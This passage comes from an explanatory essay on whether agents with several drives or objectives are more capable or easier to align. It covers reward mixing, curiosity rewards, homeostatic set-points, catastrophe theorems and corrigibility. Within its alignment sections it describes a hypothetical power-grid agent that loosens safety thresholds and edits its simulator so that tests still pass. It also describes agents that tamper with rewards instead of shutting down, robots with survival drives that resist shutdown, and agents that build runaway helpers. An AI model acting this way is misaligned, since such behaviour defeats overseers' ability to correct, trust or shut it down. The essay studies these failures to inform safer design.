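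The trade-off is worse when the needs are closely connected, because each learner may have to observe nearly everything to predict what the arbitrator will do. Engineers who already know how many samples a unit of charge is worth have little reason to build an arbitrator to work it out. Those who do build one need to test the drives together. In the food and water example, each learner's values are correct for an agent with only that goal, so testing the learners separately would not reveal that the combined agent does nothing.

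## How many objectives do today's most capable agents have?

The most capable agents of late 2026 are language models that can run programs, search the web and edit files. Laboratories train them on many rewards, but the published methods do not include separate drives that compete to choose each action.

### How laboratories train them

A language model starts by learning to predict text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and training adjusts the model to make this total as small as possible:

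$$-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the token $x_t$ after reading the earlier ones. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a Chinese laboratory's report on its own models, describes training on more than 32 trillion tokens. Prediction is a single objective, but the people who wrote the text had many, and a model that predicts them well has to learn how curious, cautious and hungry people write.

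Reinforcement learning follows, with rewards from several sources:

- For tasks with checkable answers, a program compares the answer with a known solution or runs tests on the code.
- For preferences, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns from their choices to score new ones.
- For rubrics, a language model judges an answer against a list of explicit criteria, and the judgements are then, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) puts it, "combined into a scalar reward".
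- For written principles, a language model compares answers using principles from a list, and its choices train the scoring model. Williams describes this method, called Constitutional AI.

Laboratories mix these sources. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) describes training a model from the Korean company Naver on checked tasks, agent tasks and human preferences, with extra reward terms covering format, repetition and consistent use of one language.

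Extra reward terms can account for much of what a model learns. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a model specialised in office work, whose reward was its task score minus penalties for faults such as repeated tool calls. During training, the task score rose from 69.3% to 80.3%, while the reward rose from 58.9% to 80.2%. About half of the increase in reward therefore came from avoiding penalties.

Some terms are only temporary. Kimi K2.5 can divide a job among several sub-agents, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) gives the reward for doing so as

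$$r = r_{\text{task}} + \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}}$$

The second term rewards real gains in speed, and the third rewards sub-agents for finishing their work. The developers reduce both weights to zero during training. The terms help the model discover parallel work early on, and removing them stops it from earning reward by starting sub-agents it doesn't need.

DeepSeek previously trained its models by reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks. For V4, it instead trained separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and programming, each with its own reward signals, and then trained one student model to imitate more than ten of them. The student minimises

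$$\sum_i w_i\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_i)$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the student's token probabilities $\pi_\theta$ are from those of specialist $i$, and $w_i$ is that specialist's weight. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and two equally weighted specialists give the first one probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The student would settle on 0.5. Such compromises should be uncommon, because the student learns mathematics mainly from the mathematics specialist and programming from the programming specialist. A robot's charging and cooling drives, by contrast, compete over every action.

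### Many rewards, one network

The number of objectives an agent has can depend on whether we count the standards it is judged by, the rewards it is trained on, its internal mechanisms or its motives. Today's most capable agents are judged by many standards. DeepSeek tests its models on knowledge, mathematics, programming and tool use, and users have their own purposes.

The reward also has many parts, but the learning algorithm usually receives them combined as one number per answer. DeepSeek's specialists are an exception during training because each learns from different rewards, but only the student model is kept.

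The underlying model is a single network that outputs a probability for each possible next token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro contains subnetworks called experts, and each layer selects 6 of 384 for each token to save computation. No expert has its own reward, and nothing in the network corresponds to the field robot's separate learners.

The motives are the hardest to count. A model rewarded for short answers might develop a general preference for brevity or a habit that appears only in situations like those it trained on, and the training recipe alone doesn't show which.

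### What adding up the rewards can hide

Many laboratories, including DeepSeek, train models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer gets a reward. The algorithm calculates an answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

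When there are several rewards, the usual approach is to add them up before this step. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) shows that this can erase differences. Suppose a model writes two answers, and each can earn 1 point for being correct and 1 for being short. The first earns nothing. If the second is correct but too long, the totals are 0 and 1, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the second is both correct and short, the totals are 0 and 2, the average is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41, which gives the same advantages. Meeting both requirements therefore has no more influence on training than meeting one.

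Their alternative, GDPO, normalises each reward separately and then adds the results:

| The second answer is | Totals | Advantages with GRPO | Advantages with GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but long | 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| Correct and short | 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |

A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch of questions so they don't grow as designers add rewards. *BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image captioning, proves that GRPO in general gives two answers with the same weighted total the same advantage, whatever mix of rewards produced that total.

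GDPO doesn't recover every difference between answers. Suppose three answers score 1, 1 and 0 for correctness and 0, 0 and 1 for length. With equal weights, the two sets of normalised scores cancel exactly, so the model learns nothing from this group under GDPO either, although Liu and colleagues say that GDPO gives non-zero advantages here.

Separate normalisation also changes how much each reward counts as training goes on. If 8 out of 16 answers are too long, each of those gets −0.97 for length, but if only one is too long, it gets −3.75. The weight of brevity relative to correctness therefore depends on how the model is currently doing. This is a little like the shifting weight of charge relative to temperature in a homeostatic robot, and in both cases the learner still receives one number.

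Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with one reward for correct answers and one for staying under 4,000 tokens. These are its results on AIME, a mathematics competition:

| Training | Correct | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only for correct answers | 53.3% | 29.2% |
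| GDPO, length reward only for correct answers | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With two independent rewards, both methods made the model less accurate, because brevity is much easier to learn than mathematics and the model learned it first. Reducing the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how often answers exceeded the length limit. On AIME, only a weight of 0.25 clearly made answers exceed it more often.

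Rewarding short answers only when they were correct worked better. A wrong answer then scores 0, a correct but long one scores 1, and a correct and short one scores 2. No weighted sum of the original rewards gives these scores, because brevity adds a point only when the answer is correct. A designer can therefore make one objective count only once another is met, which isn't possible with fixed weights, and still train on one number.

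Researchers have since proposed other fixes. *SAW* (2026) changes the reward weights during training, because the reward for correctness can level off while the model is still learning the format. *CorrGRPO* (2026) adjusts for correlation between rewards and can be combined with GDPO, although the combination may not always help. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that GDPO is still a form of implicit weighting, so conflicting preferences can still interfere with each other in the shared network. Agent57's designers reduced similar interference by using separate networks.

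### Tests where the agent must discover the goal

Mathematics problems come with a stated goal. ARC-AGI-3, a test the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, is closer to an open environment. It puts agents in interactive environments without telling them the rules or the goal (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Curiosity should help here, since an agent can only find out what to do by trying things.

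| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Frontier models at launch | Under 1% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

The March figure comes from the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3*. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported the November scores on the standard setup in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The 100% score comes from TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026).

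The two setups run the same model weights with different software around them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The developer Simon Willison explains that the adapted setup preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. Running GPT-6 Astra cost about $19,000 in the adapted setup, compared with $26,000 in the standard one. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8% in the official setup, which The Decoder attributes to the loss of its reasoning after each action.

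Better memory raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 37 percentage points without any change to its rewards. The forgetful bird in Sorg and colleagues' experiments also benefited from a memory, more than it did from an extra reward.

The models don't just try everything until something works, either. ARC-AGI-3 considers the number of actions, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline to carry out a solution.

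No laboratory appears to have credited these results to curiosity or any other explicit drive. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to research on "pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", a description too general to show whether it has an explicit drive. Tufa Labs won the foundation's separate contest for open-source systems that can run offline, with a score of 72.56%. Faisal attributes the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and to systems that adapt during the test.

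### Giving language models curiosity

Preference training tends to make a model's answers more alike. Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025) tried to counter this in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* by adding a curiosity reward to the preference score. A small network predicts how the model's internal representation of the text will change with the next token, and the reward grows with the prediction error. The model gets this reward only when it chooses a token other than the most likely one, because there is little to explore where the next token is almost certain.

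On a summarisation task, a 2-billion-parameter model became more varied without losing quality:

| Training | Variety of wording | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.40 | −0.52 |
| Preferences only | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| Preferences and curiosity | 0.28 | 0.95 |

Curiosity recovered over a third of the variety that preference training had removed, but less than a tenth in a 7-billion-parameter version of the model.

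More varied summaries are useful, but they fall short of curiosity about the world. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue that today's language-model agents explore only by sampling different outputs from a fixed model. They would reserve the word "curious" for an agent that predicts how its environment will respond, learns from what it observes, chooses actions to improve its predictions, and keeps the improvement after the observations have left its context (the text it can currently read). In open-ended settings, the agent must also choose what to investigate.

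An agent studying a new material could generate ten hypotheses and test them in any order. A curious agent would choose the experiment that best distinguishes between the hypotheses, run it, and use the result to choose the next. The curiosity reward of Sun and colleagues would probably not meet this standard, because it is based on the model's own text rather than on responses from an outside environment.

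The weak point of the argument is that a language model can also learn from its context. If it reads the results of nine experiments, it may predict the tenth better even though its weights haven't changed. Amayuelas and colleagues leave open whether this could count as improving a model of the environment. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, examine whether it could at least supply a curiosity reward. Their best candidate rewards an observation by how much it improves the model's predictions of everything that comes later. On average,

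$$\text{reward} = \text{information gain} + \text{carry-over} - \text{shortfall}$$

The carry-over arises because one situation leads to the next. Seeing where a ball is now helps even an agent that already knows all the physics predict where the ball will be in a moment. An agent could therefore earn reward without learning anything about how the world works. The shortfall covers lessons that later observations don't reflect, and it shrinks to zero as the run gets longer.

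Elmoznino and colleagues prove that no reward calculated from a finite number of such predictions equals the information gain in every environment. The method does work when each result depends only on the chosen action and the unknown facts, as when a chemist tests separate samples. The carry-over is then zero, and in controlled experiments their agents learned to explore optimally. A robot driving across a desert is in the harder case, because each move determines where the next one starts.

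Designers can also get varied behaviour without a bonus for variety. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single reward with a range of possible rewards and counts the best of several attempts under each. Suppose half of users want answer A and half want answer B. A model that always gives A satisfies 50% of users, even with two attempts. One that picks A or B at random on each attempt also satisfies 50% on average with one attempt, but 75% with two. This method extends the retry method that Nishimori and colleagues tested in Craftax to cases where the designer isn't sure what the reward should be.

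### Values and free time

A language model can also receive its motives as instructions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues built a simulated household agent with seven values in *Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026): physical security, secure surroundings, pleasure, stimulation, achievement, stewardship and enrichment. Each value has a fixed weight, and the weights make up the agent's personality. The language model proposes a list of subgoals that should increase the weighted total and, in a second role, criticises the list. A conventional planning program then works out the actions.

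Suppose tidying a room adds 5 units of stewardship and reading a book adds 2 units of enrichment. An agent with weights of 0.2 on stewardship and 0.8 on enrichment values tidying at 1.0 and reading at 1.6, so it reads. Swapping the weights raises tidying to 4.0 and lowers reading to 0.4, so the agent tidies. Repeating an action earns less each time, so the agent has no reason to keep cleaning a table that is already clean.

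Zhang and colleagues report that their agent showed coherent, self-directed behaviour that agents driven by instructions or simple needs didn't. But one of their measures is total value gained, which their agent was trying to maximise and the instruction-driven agent was not. Their agent also trades its seven values against each other at fixed rates, so it has one objective with seven terms.

In another experiment, language-model agents had no task. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, gave each of 13 Claude Opus 4.7 agents a body on a simulated island with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. A text file described the agent as curious, easily bored and keen to explore. Five more agents ran without the file and with a shorter prompt. Each agent spent 30 hours on the island. The researchers reset the island and the agent's context every hour, but the agent could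 keep notes.

The agents with the file built towers, climbed hills, drew patterns and invented versions of basketball and bowling. One compared throws from the ground with throws in mid-air and recorded that a block inherits the thrower's upward speed. Eight of the agents reached the island's highest point. Another never stood on a raised platform and spent most of its time making pictures out of cubes. Some agents rested, sending only a single dot in reply to each automatic prompt to continue.

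This free time made the agents more capable. Cloos and colleagues then gave them four measurable goals, such as building the tallest possible tower in a fixed time, and the agents generally did better than ones new to the island. Deleting the notes on a technique made an agent worse at the task that required it, and deleting a false belief made it better. So the agents had learned something lasting, although their weights never changed. That meets at least one of Amayuelas and colleagues' conditions for curiosity. However, Cloos and colleagues compared agents with and without 30 hours of experience, so their results don't measure how much the description of a curious character contributed.

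### Have these agents outgrown drives, or do they already have them?

The results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that general learning may have made explicit drives unnecessary. In eight months, frontier models' scores rose from under 1% to 79% on a test where they have to discover the goal, and no published account attributes the gain to built-in curiosity. This fits Sorg and colleagues' conjecture that internal rewards help less as agents become less limited.

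But nobody appears to have published a test of this that compares two frontier models differing only in whether they have a drive. The models also learned from text by people who do have drives. A model can pick up a habit such as trying every button once without having the curiosity that led people to it. Models may therefore benefit from exploring that people have already done, but this would help an agent less in a world unlike anything people have written about.

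These agents could also be seen as multi-drive already, since their training rewards correctness, brevity, good format and users' approval. Those rewards can conflict, as they did when the reward for short answers made a model worse at mathematics. But a drive needs a reward or target of its own, and these rewards normally stop when training does. A model in use may still act as though it had a separate drive for brevity, or it may have learned a single set of habits that balances everything it was rewarded for. Its behaviour alone can't show how many drives it has, because almost any consistent behaviour would be optimal under some single reward.

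The clearest candidates for drives in a running agent are currently the file that describes a curious character and the household agent's list of weighted values. Both are written in plain language, so an engineer can edit either in a minute without retraining the model.

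## Do several objectives make an agent easier to align?

Editing an agent's values helps only if people know which values to write down. Some researchers argue that people can't write down enough of what they want for any fixed objective to be safe. The case for several drives therefore depends on whether they would cover what a fixed objective leaves out or introduce new gaps.

### The case against a fixed objective

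*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies objectives that score outcomes, not how the agent brings them about. An outcome here is the whole record of what happens while the agent operates. The designer has true preferences $r^*$, but the agent maximises a proxy $\hat r$ and knows its environment well enough to find the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

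They define a catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. In one, the agent acts without any information about the world or what people want. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network would fall over, useless but harmless. In the other, a very capable agent maximises an objective unrelated to anyone's preferences, such as a random formula that turns camera images into rewards. It would rearrange the world to produce the highest-scoring images, leaving people with little they value. The threshold for a catastrophe, $V^\dagger$, lies between these baselines, so a catastrophe leaves the designer worse off than the uninformed agent would.

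Their main theorem gives the least information about $r^*$, in bits, that the proxy must contain to stay above the threshold:

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\left[V^\dagger \log_2\frac{V^\dagger}{\epsilon} + (1-V^\dagger)\log_2\frac{1-V^\dagger}{1-\epsilon}\right]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the average value people get when the agent maximises an unrelated objective, plus half a standard deviation. The bracketed term is roughly the information needed to pick out one safe outcome, which is about 4 bits when $V^\dagger = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$.

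The other factor makes the total large. The designer writes the objective before anyone knows which outcomes the agent will be able to produce, so the objective has to identify a long list of safe outcomes. $p$ is the chance that a capable agent could produce any particular one. If $p$ is one in a billion, the 4 bits become 4 billion bits, or 500 megabytes.

Marklund and colleagues expect the real figure to be prohibitive. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and the list might have to include millions or billions of outcomes. But the bound covers only the information needed to narrow the possibilities to a safe outcome, which could be far less than a full description would require.

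The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. A second version lets the agent generalise within groups of equally good outcomes, but the paper argues that these groups may be no easier to attain than single outcomes. This seems doubtful for a broad group such as "the power stays on and the safety systems still work". If a capable agent could achieve that half the time, the multiplier would be 2. The size of the problem therefore depends on how well an agent can generalise people's preferences, which the theorem doesn't measure.

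Limited capability helps because a weak agent can't find the extreme strategies that lead to the worst outcomes. Marklund and colleagues model this by penalising the agent for moving away from the best uninformed policies. Under mild conditions, some combination of proxy and optimisation level does better than those policies, however little the designer communicates. They call this Goldilocks' law. Laboratories do something similar when they keep a language model close to its pretrained version or stop training early. But the law doesn't specify where to stop, and holding an agent back also limits how useful it can be.

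### Do drives escape the theorem?

It still applies to a fixed mix of goals about outcomes. Marklund and colleagues explicitly allow a reward that combines test results, human preferences and written principles. The homeostatic formulas also qualify, because an outcome includes the agent's whole history, including every change in its hunger or charge. So do the non-linear rules that no weighted sum can reproduce.

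One of their examples already has two goals. An agent that runs the software for a power grid is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then modifies the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designers could close either loophole after finding it, but they couldn't list every loophole in advance.

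The theorem doesn't cover rules that score actions directly. An agent that learns to imitate people has an objective of this type, and so does a robot that loses points for leaving the mapped area, whatever it finds there. The drawback is that designers have to know which actions are good. With a goal about outcomes, they can reward an agent for curing a disease without knowing how to cure it.

The theorem also doesn't cover objectives that people keep correcting, because it assumes the designer specifies the reward once. A drive that strengthens as the battery runs down is still a fixed objective in this sense, because its rule stays the same and people provide no new information. Marklund and colleagues suggest that continual feedback could reduce the risk, but they leave open when it would prevent a catastrophe and whether trained agents with fixed weights behave as if they were maximising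 an objective. Some multi-drive designs therefore fall outside the theorem's assumptions, but this doesn't show that they are safe.

### What happens to a forgotten good

Multiple drives help more directly when a single objective leaves out something people care about. Suppose an agent divides a budget of 9 units among three goods, and people value the result at the sum of the square roots of the three amounts.

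| Goods the agent pursues | How it divides the budget | True value |
|---|---|---|
| One | 9, 0, 0 | 3.00 |
| Two | 4.5, 4.5, 0 | 4.24 |
| All three | 3, 3, 3 | 5.20 |

If the budget starts out evenly divided, an agent that pursues only two of the goods reduces the true value from 5.20 to 4.24. The example follows a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They prove that if the agent's optimisation converges, every good missing from its objective ends up at its minimum. If such a good were still above its minimum, the agent could raise its score by moving resources from it to a good in its objective.

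The loss here is modest because having none of a good is only worth zero, but some shortages are much worse. If people instead valued the result at the sum of the natural logarithms of the three amounts, an even split would be worth 3.3. Cutting the third good to 0.001 and dividing the rest between the other two would lower the value to −3.9, and it would fall without limit as the third good approached zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the damage has no limit when the agent can push one good low enough and more of the others can't make up for an extreme lack of it.

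They also describe a content recommender that affects four things people value: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. A balanced system scores 5 on each, for a total of 20. One that maximises only revenue and engagement scores about 7.1 on each, for a total of 14.1. In their simulation the total rose at first and fell later, so a short trial could have made the incomplete objective look like a success.

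Adding the missing goods helps, but a complete list isn't enough. In the earlier example with a budget of 9, an agent could pursue all three goods but simply add up their weighted amounts. If the designers give the first good a weight of 1.01 and the others 1, the agent spends everything on the first. The true value is then 3.00, 42% below the best possible, because of a 1% error in one weight.

An agent that adds up square roots is much less sensitive to mistakes in the weights. If the designers double the weight of one good by mistake, it divides the budget into 6, 1.5 and 1.5, for a true value of 4.90, only 6% below the best. The shape of the objectives can therefore matter as much as their number.

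*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model to agents that care about every attribute people care about, and finds conditions under which catastrophic proxies can still exist. In its example of such a proxy, the world is described by one number between 0 and 1, and the proxy is highest at the point people like least. Weak optimisation has erratic effects, but strong optimisation almost always ends at that point.

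### Objectives with a limit

The square roots produce diminishing returns, meaning each extra unit adds less value than the one before. They make the agent spread its efforts, but it never has enough, so if its budget rose to 900, it would use all 900. A homeostatic objective penalises excess as well as shortage, so an agent with a set-point of 3 for each good would use 9 units and stop.

*From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2025) recommends homeostasis for bounded needs such as food and diminishing returns for open-ended goals such as earning money. Set-points can even protect a good that the designers forgot. Suppose there is a budget of 9 units and three goods matter, but the agent has set-points for only two. If each set-point is 3, the agent has no reason to take the last 3 units, and the third good may survive. This depends on luck, because with set-points of 4.5 the agent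 would use up the whole budget.

Pihlakas tested whether agents could learn such objectives in a small grid world. Each test lasted 400 steps. The trained agents used three standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, each with three types of network, and practised for about a million steps. In the second and third tests, the score penalised both too little and too much food or water.

| Test | Random agent | Nine trained agents | GPT-4o mini | Hand-written rules |
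|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat as much as possible | 0.85 | 0.50 to 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Keep food near its set-point | −90.75 | −92.35 to −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Keep food and water near their set-points | −181.76 | −184.61 to −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |

Some of the agents were almost perfect at eating as much as possible, but none did noticeably better than chance at eating the right amount. The hand-written rules did well, so the bounded objective was achievable, but it couldn't make the agents moderate because they hadn't learned it. When training and testing used the same map, the best agent improved to −72.91, still far below the rules' score.

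In another test, food grew back more slowly when little was left. The random agent scored 9.04, more than any other agent, because the food had time to spread across the map before the agent found it. This result is a small example of the harmless incompetence that Marklund and colleagues describe.

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) ran longer tests on two small language models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They told each model what to aim for and let it choose 100 actions in a row, running each test ten times. Both models mostly succeeded when they had one quantity to keep near its target. When they had two, both sometimes pushed one far beyond its target, although the two quantities didn't affect each other.

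These failures often followed a good start. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities fairly close to their targets of 100 for about 40 steps, then kept adding to the second until it was more than 220 above its target. In another, it added larger and larger amounts, up to 325 units at a time, and the second quantity ended almost 11,000 above its target. The models should have done nothing and let the level fall, as they had when there was only one quantity.

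Claude 3.5 Haiku also had trouble balancing two objectives with diminishing returns. At each step, it had 10 units to divide between them. In one run without an explicit instruction to balance the objectives, it began with fairly even splits but gave everything to the first objective from the eleventh step on, finishing with totals of 1,076 and 154. An explicit hint about balancing improved the results but didn't prevent every failure.

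Pihlakas and Kuriakose published selected examples and no failure rates, so it isn't clear how common the problem was. They suggest that the models may have started copying their own earlier actions, or that training on added-up rewards taught them to favour one objective, but they tested neither explanation. The models were much weaker than those of late 2026, and the objectives were given only as instructions and played no part in training. The experiment shows that an agent can understand several bounded goals, pursue them well for a while and then lose track of them, which a short test would miss.

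### Moderate agents with immoderate helpers

A satisfied agent might still build a helper that is never satisfied. Suppose a field robot's battery is at its set-point, but there is a 1% chance that it will fall 10 units short. If the penalty is the square of the shortfall, the expected penalty is 1. If the robot can write a program that keeps its battery charged, and writing it adds a penalty of only 0.1, the robot gains by writing it, even if the program seizes every power source within reach. Penalizing the robot's effort wouldn't prevent this either, because the program does the work and may not have the same penalty.

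Defenders of homeostatic agents reply that an agent with many objectives has to count the damage such a helper does to all of them. They add that the agent can also apply diminishing returns to safeguards, so that it eventually stops building them. This is a good answer for any harm the objectives cover. But if the helper damages something that nobody put on the list, the agent doesn't count that damage, and the forgotten good is lost again.

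Pihlakas has planned a test of this problem in which the agent can create either well-behaved or runaway helpers and must learn to create only the well-behaved ones.

### Can several proxies protect one another?

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Pihlakas argues that balancing several objectives reduces this problem, because a trick that raises one measure will often leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

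Whether this works depends on how the agent combines the proxy measures. Suppose each one independently has a 20% chance of containing a loophole that allows an unlimited score.

| What the agent maximises | Loopholes it needs | Chance it can cheat |
|---|---|---|
| One proxy | That one | 20% |
| Sum of three proxies | Any one of the three | 49% |
| Lowest of three proxies | All three | 0.8% |

Adding two proxies more than doubles the risk in the second row and divides it by 25 in the third, to 0.8%. But the 0.8% figure assumes that the loopholes are independent. If the same language model judges honesty, helpfulness and safety, an answer that wrongly scores well on one may do so on all three. With fully shared loopholes, the chance is 20% in every row. Maximising the lowest score also makes the agent fragile, because one broken proxy that always reads zero removes any reward for improving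 the others.

Pihlakas writes that cheating should not be possible in the grid-world tests, because the scoring combines several objectives with diminishing returns. That may be true of a small world whose designer wrote every rule. But the power-grid agent could satisfy both of its measures by cheating on each one separately.

An extra reward can also cause new failures. The reward for short answers made Liu and colleagues' model less accurate, and Metoyer's agents gave up their main task to keep resetting their needs. Neither experiment tested the argument about proxies, because neither compared how often agents cheat with one reward and with several.

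### The cost of agreeing on more objectives

Each new objective also gives people something else to agree on. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, models alignment as a conversation in which $N$ participants, both people and AI systems, have to reach similar judgements about $M$ objectives. In the worst case, the number of bits they must exchange is at least proportional to

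$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the disagreement they can tolerate. Going from 5 objectives to 20 makes this minimum four times as large. Doubling the number of participants also makes it four times as large, while reducing the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.01 only doubles it. The result applies even to perfectly rational participants with unlimited computing power.

Nayebi also gives a procedure that is guaranteed to reach agreement, but part of the work it requires grows with the cube of $M$, so four times as many objectives make that part 64 times as large. The participants want to limit the chance of failing on any objective, so they have to be surer about each one when there are more of them. Nayebi concludes that people should agree on a small set of values for AI systems instead of trying to encode all human values.

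This is a serious drawback, but $M$ is the number of objectives people must agree on, which may differ from the number of drives in the agent. Twenty internal drives could serve one agreed goal, as thirst served eating in the hungry-thirsty experiment. Merging twenty human values into one reward wouldn't remove the disagreements either. The participants might find it easier to agree on a total score than on all its parts, but they would still have to settle how much each value counts. They could also all agree on an objective that is wrong because it leaves something out.

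Nayebi argues that some reward hacking is inevitable for agents with limited data when there are very many possible situations, because rare and very harmful ones will be missing from the samples. Nayebi recommends concentrating oversight on situations where mistakes would be dangerous. Open environments make this harder, because designers don't know all of those situations beforehand.

### Putting safety ahead of the task

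*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes a short list in order of priority. An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. The proposed agent has five objectives:

1. Wait for a person's approval before acting.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid effects that close off future options.
5. Do the task.

The agent adds up the five scores, with weights far enough apart that lower objectives can't outweigh the most important ones. Suppose the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, and the task score lies between −1 and 1. An agent that acts without waiting gets −1 on the first objective instead of +1, so it loses 20 points. It could gain at most 12 from truthfulness, 5 from avoiding irreversible effects and 2 from the task, for a total of 19. Waiting therefore always scores higher, as long as it also keeps the off switch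 working.

Nayebi proves that no single reward can make an agent corrigible in every environment of a certain type. Each of these environments has a shutdown action that gives no reward, disasters that are wrongly scored as good, and an action that sets all future rewards to a number more than twice as high as any ordinary reward. An agent that maximises its reward would therefore tamper with it instead of shutting down.

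Corrigibility does not require separate drives. The proposed agent also maximises one number, the weighted sum of its five scores. It behaves better because that sum includes a large reward for waiting that does not depend on what happens next. An engineer who put the same reward into a single formula would get the same behaviour. The first objective scores an action, so it also falls outside the theorem of Marklund and colleagues. Keeping the five scores separate mainly helps engineers see whether the task could ever outweigh safety.

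The agent's safety also depends on the people who supervise it. A corrigible agent always waits for approval when it can, so a supervisor who approves everything could let it do a lot of harm. Nayebi proves that people benefit on average if the supervisor reliably stops actions that are worse than shutting down, and if shutting down is not harmful on average.

If the agent must learn the five scores, Nayebi shows that its chance of breaking a safety rule in a single step is at most proportional to the errors in its learning and planning. This guarantee requires the learned total to be nearly right in every possible situation, including ones no tester has seen. Ranking the scores can also make a mistake more serious. If the agent's truthfulness score is wrong in unfamiliar situations, the error counts six times as much as the task score. Nayebi accepts that the remaining problem is to collect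 good enough data and generalise from it, which is also the problem with a single learned reward.

### Survival and curiosity

Nayebi's definition of corrigibility requires that an agent neither prevent its own shutdown nor seek it. A drive for upkeep can violate both conditions. Suppose the field robot has collected every sample on its list. If it earns points only for samples, it loses nothing when the engineers switch it off. If it also earns 2 points for every hour its battery is charged, it loses 20 points when they switch it off for ten hours, so it has a reason to resist.

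Suppose instead that the robot loses a point for every hour its charge is low and scores zero for every hour it is switched off. If it expects ten hours of low charge, it can avoid losing ten points by switching itself off, even if the engineers still need it. Designers can try to make the robot indifferent to the off switch, but Nayebi points out that such methods do not ensure that an agent is honest or that any agents it creates can be shut down.

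A robot whose only objective is to collect samples also has a reason to avoid being switched off while any remain, just as the far-sighted robot had a reason to recharge. With a survival drive, it would still have a reason after collecting them all.

Curiosity carries a different risk, because a formula for novelty or information gain contains almost no information about what people want. Such a formula is very close to what Marklund and colleagues call an uninformed reward function, the objective behind their worse baseline. A weak agent that maximises novelty wanders around a maze, but a very capable one could create strange situations just to observe them. One simple agent showed a mild version of this when it kept returning to slippery ice to study it and slid into the lava.

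Such a drive is less dangerous when it has a small weight, fades as the agent learns, and ranks below safety. Some drives can also make an agent more careful. The simulated bird did best with a strong penalty for places where its predictions had been wrong, and a similar penalty could keep a robot away from situations it doesn't understand. But curiosity rewards seeking out those situations, so an agent with both drives would need a rule for when it may explore.

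## Which kind of agent is easier to predict?

People who oversee an agent may want to predict the outcomes it will bring about, the actions it will take to achieve them, or how its behaviour will change in an unfamiliar situation. An agent can be easy to predict in one of these ways and hard to predict in another.

### Ends, means and new situations

Someone playing Go against AlphaZero can be almost certain of losing but can't predict the program's next move. Knowing the program's single objective is enough to predict the result because the program is so good at achieving it. The objective is little help in predicting the moves, since anyone who could work them out from it could play as well as the program. Similarly, the designers of the hypothetical power-grid agent behind the catastrophe theorem know exactly what they reward but not which loophole the agent will find.

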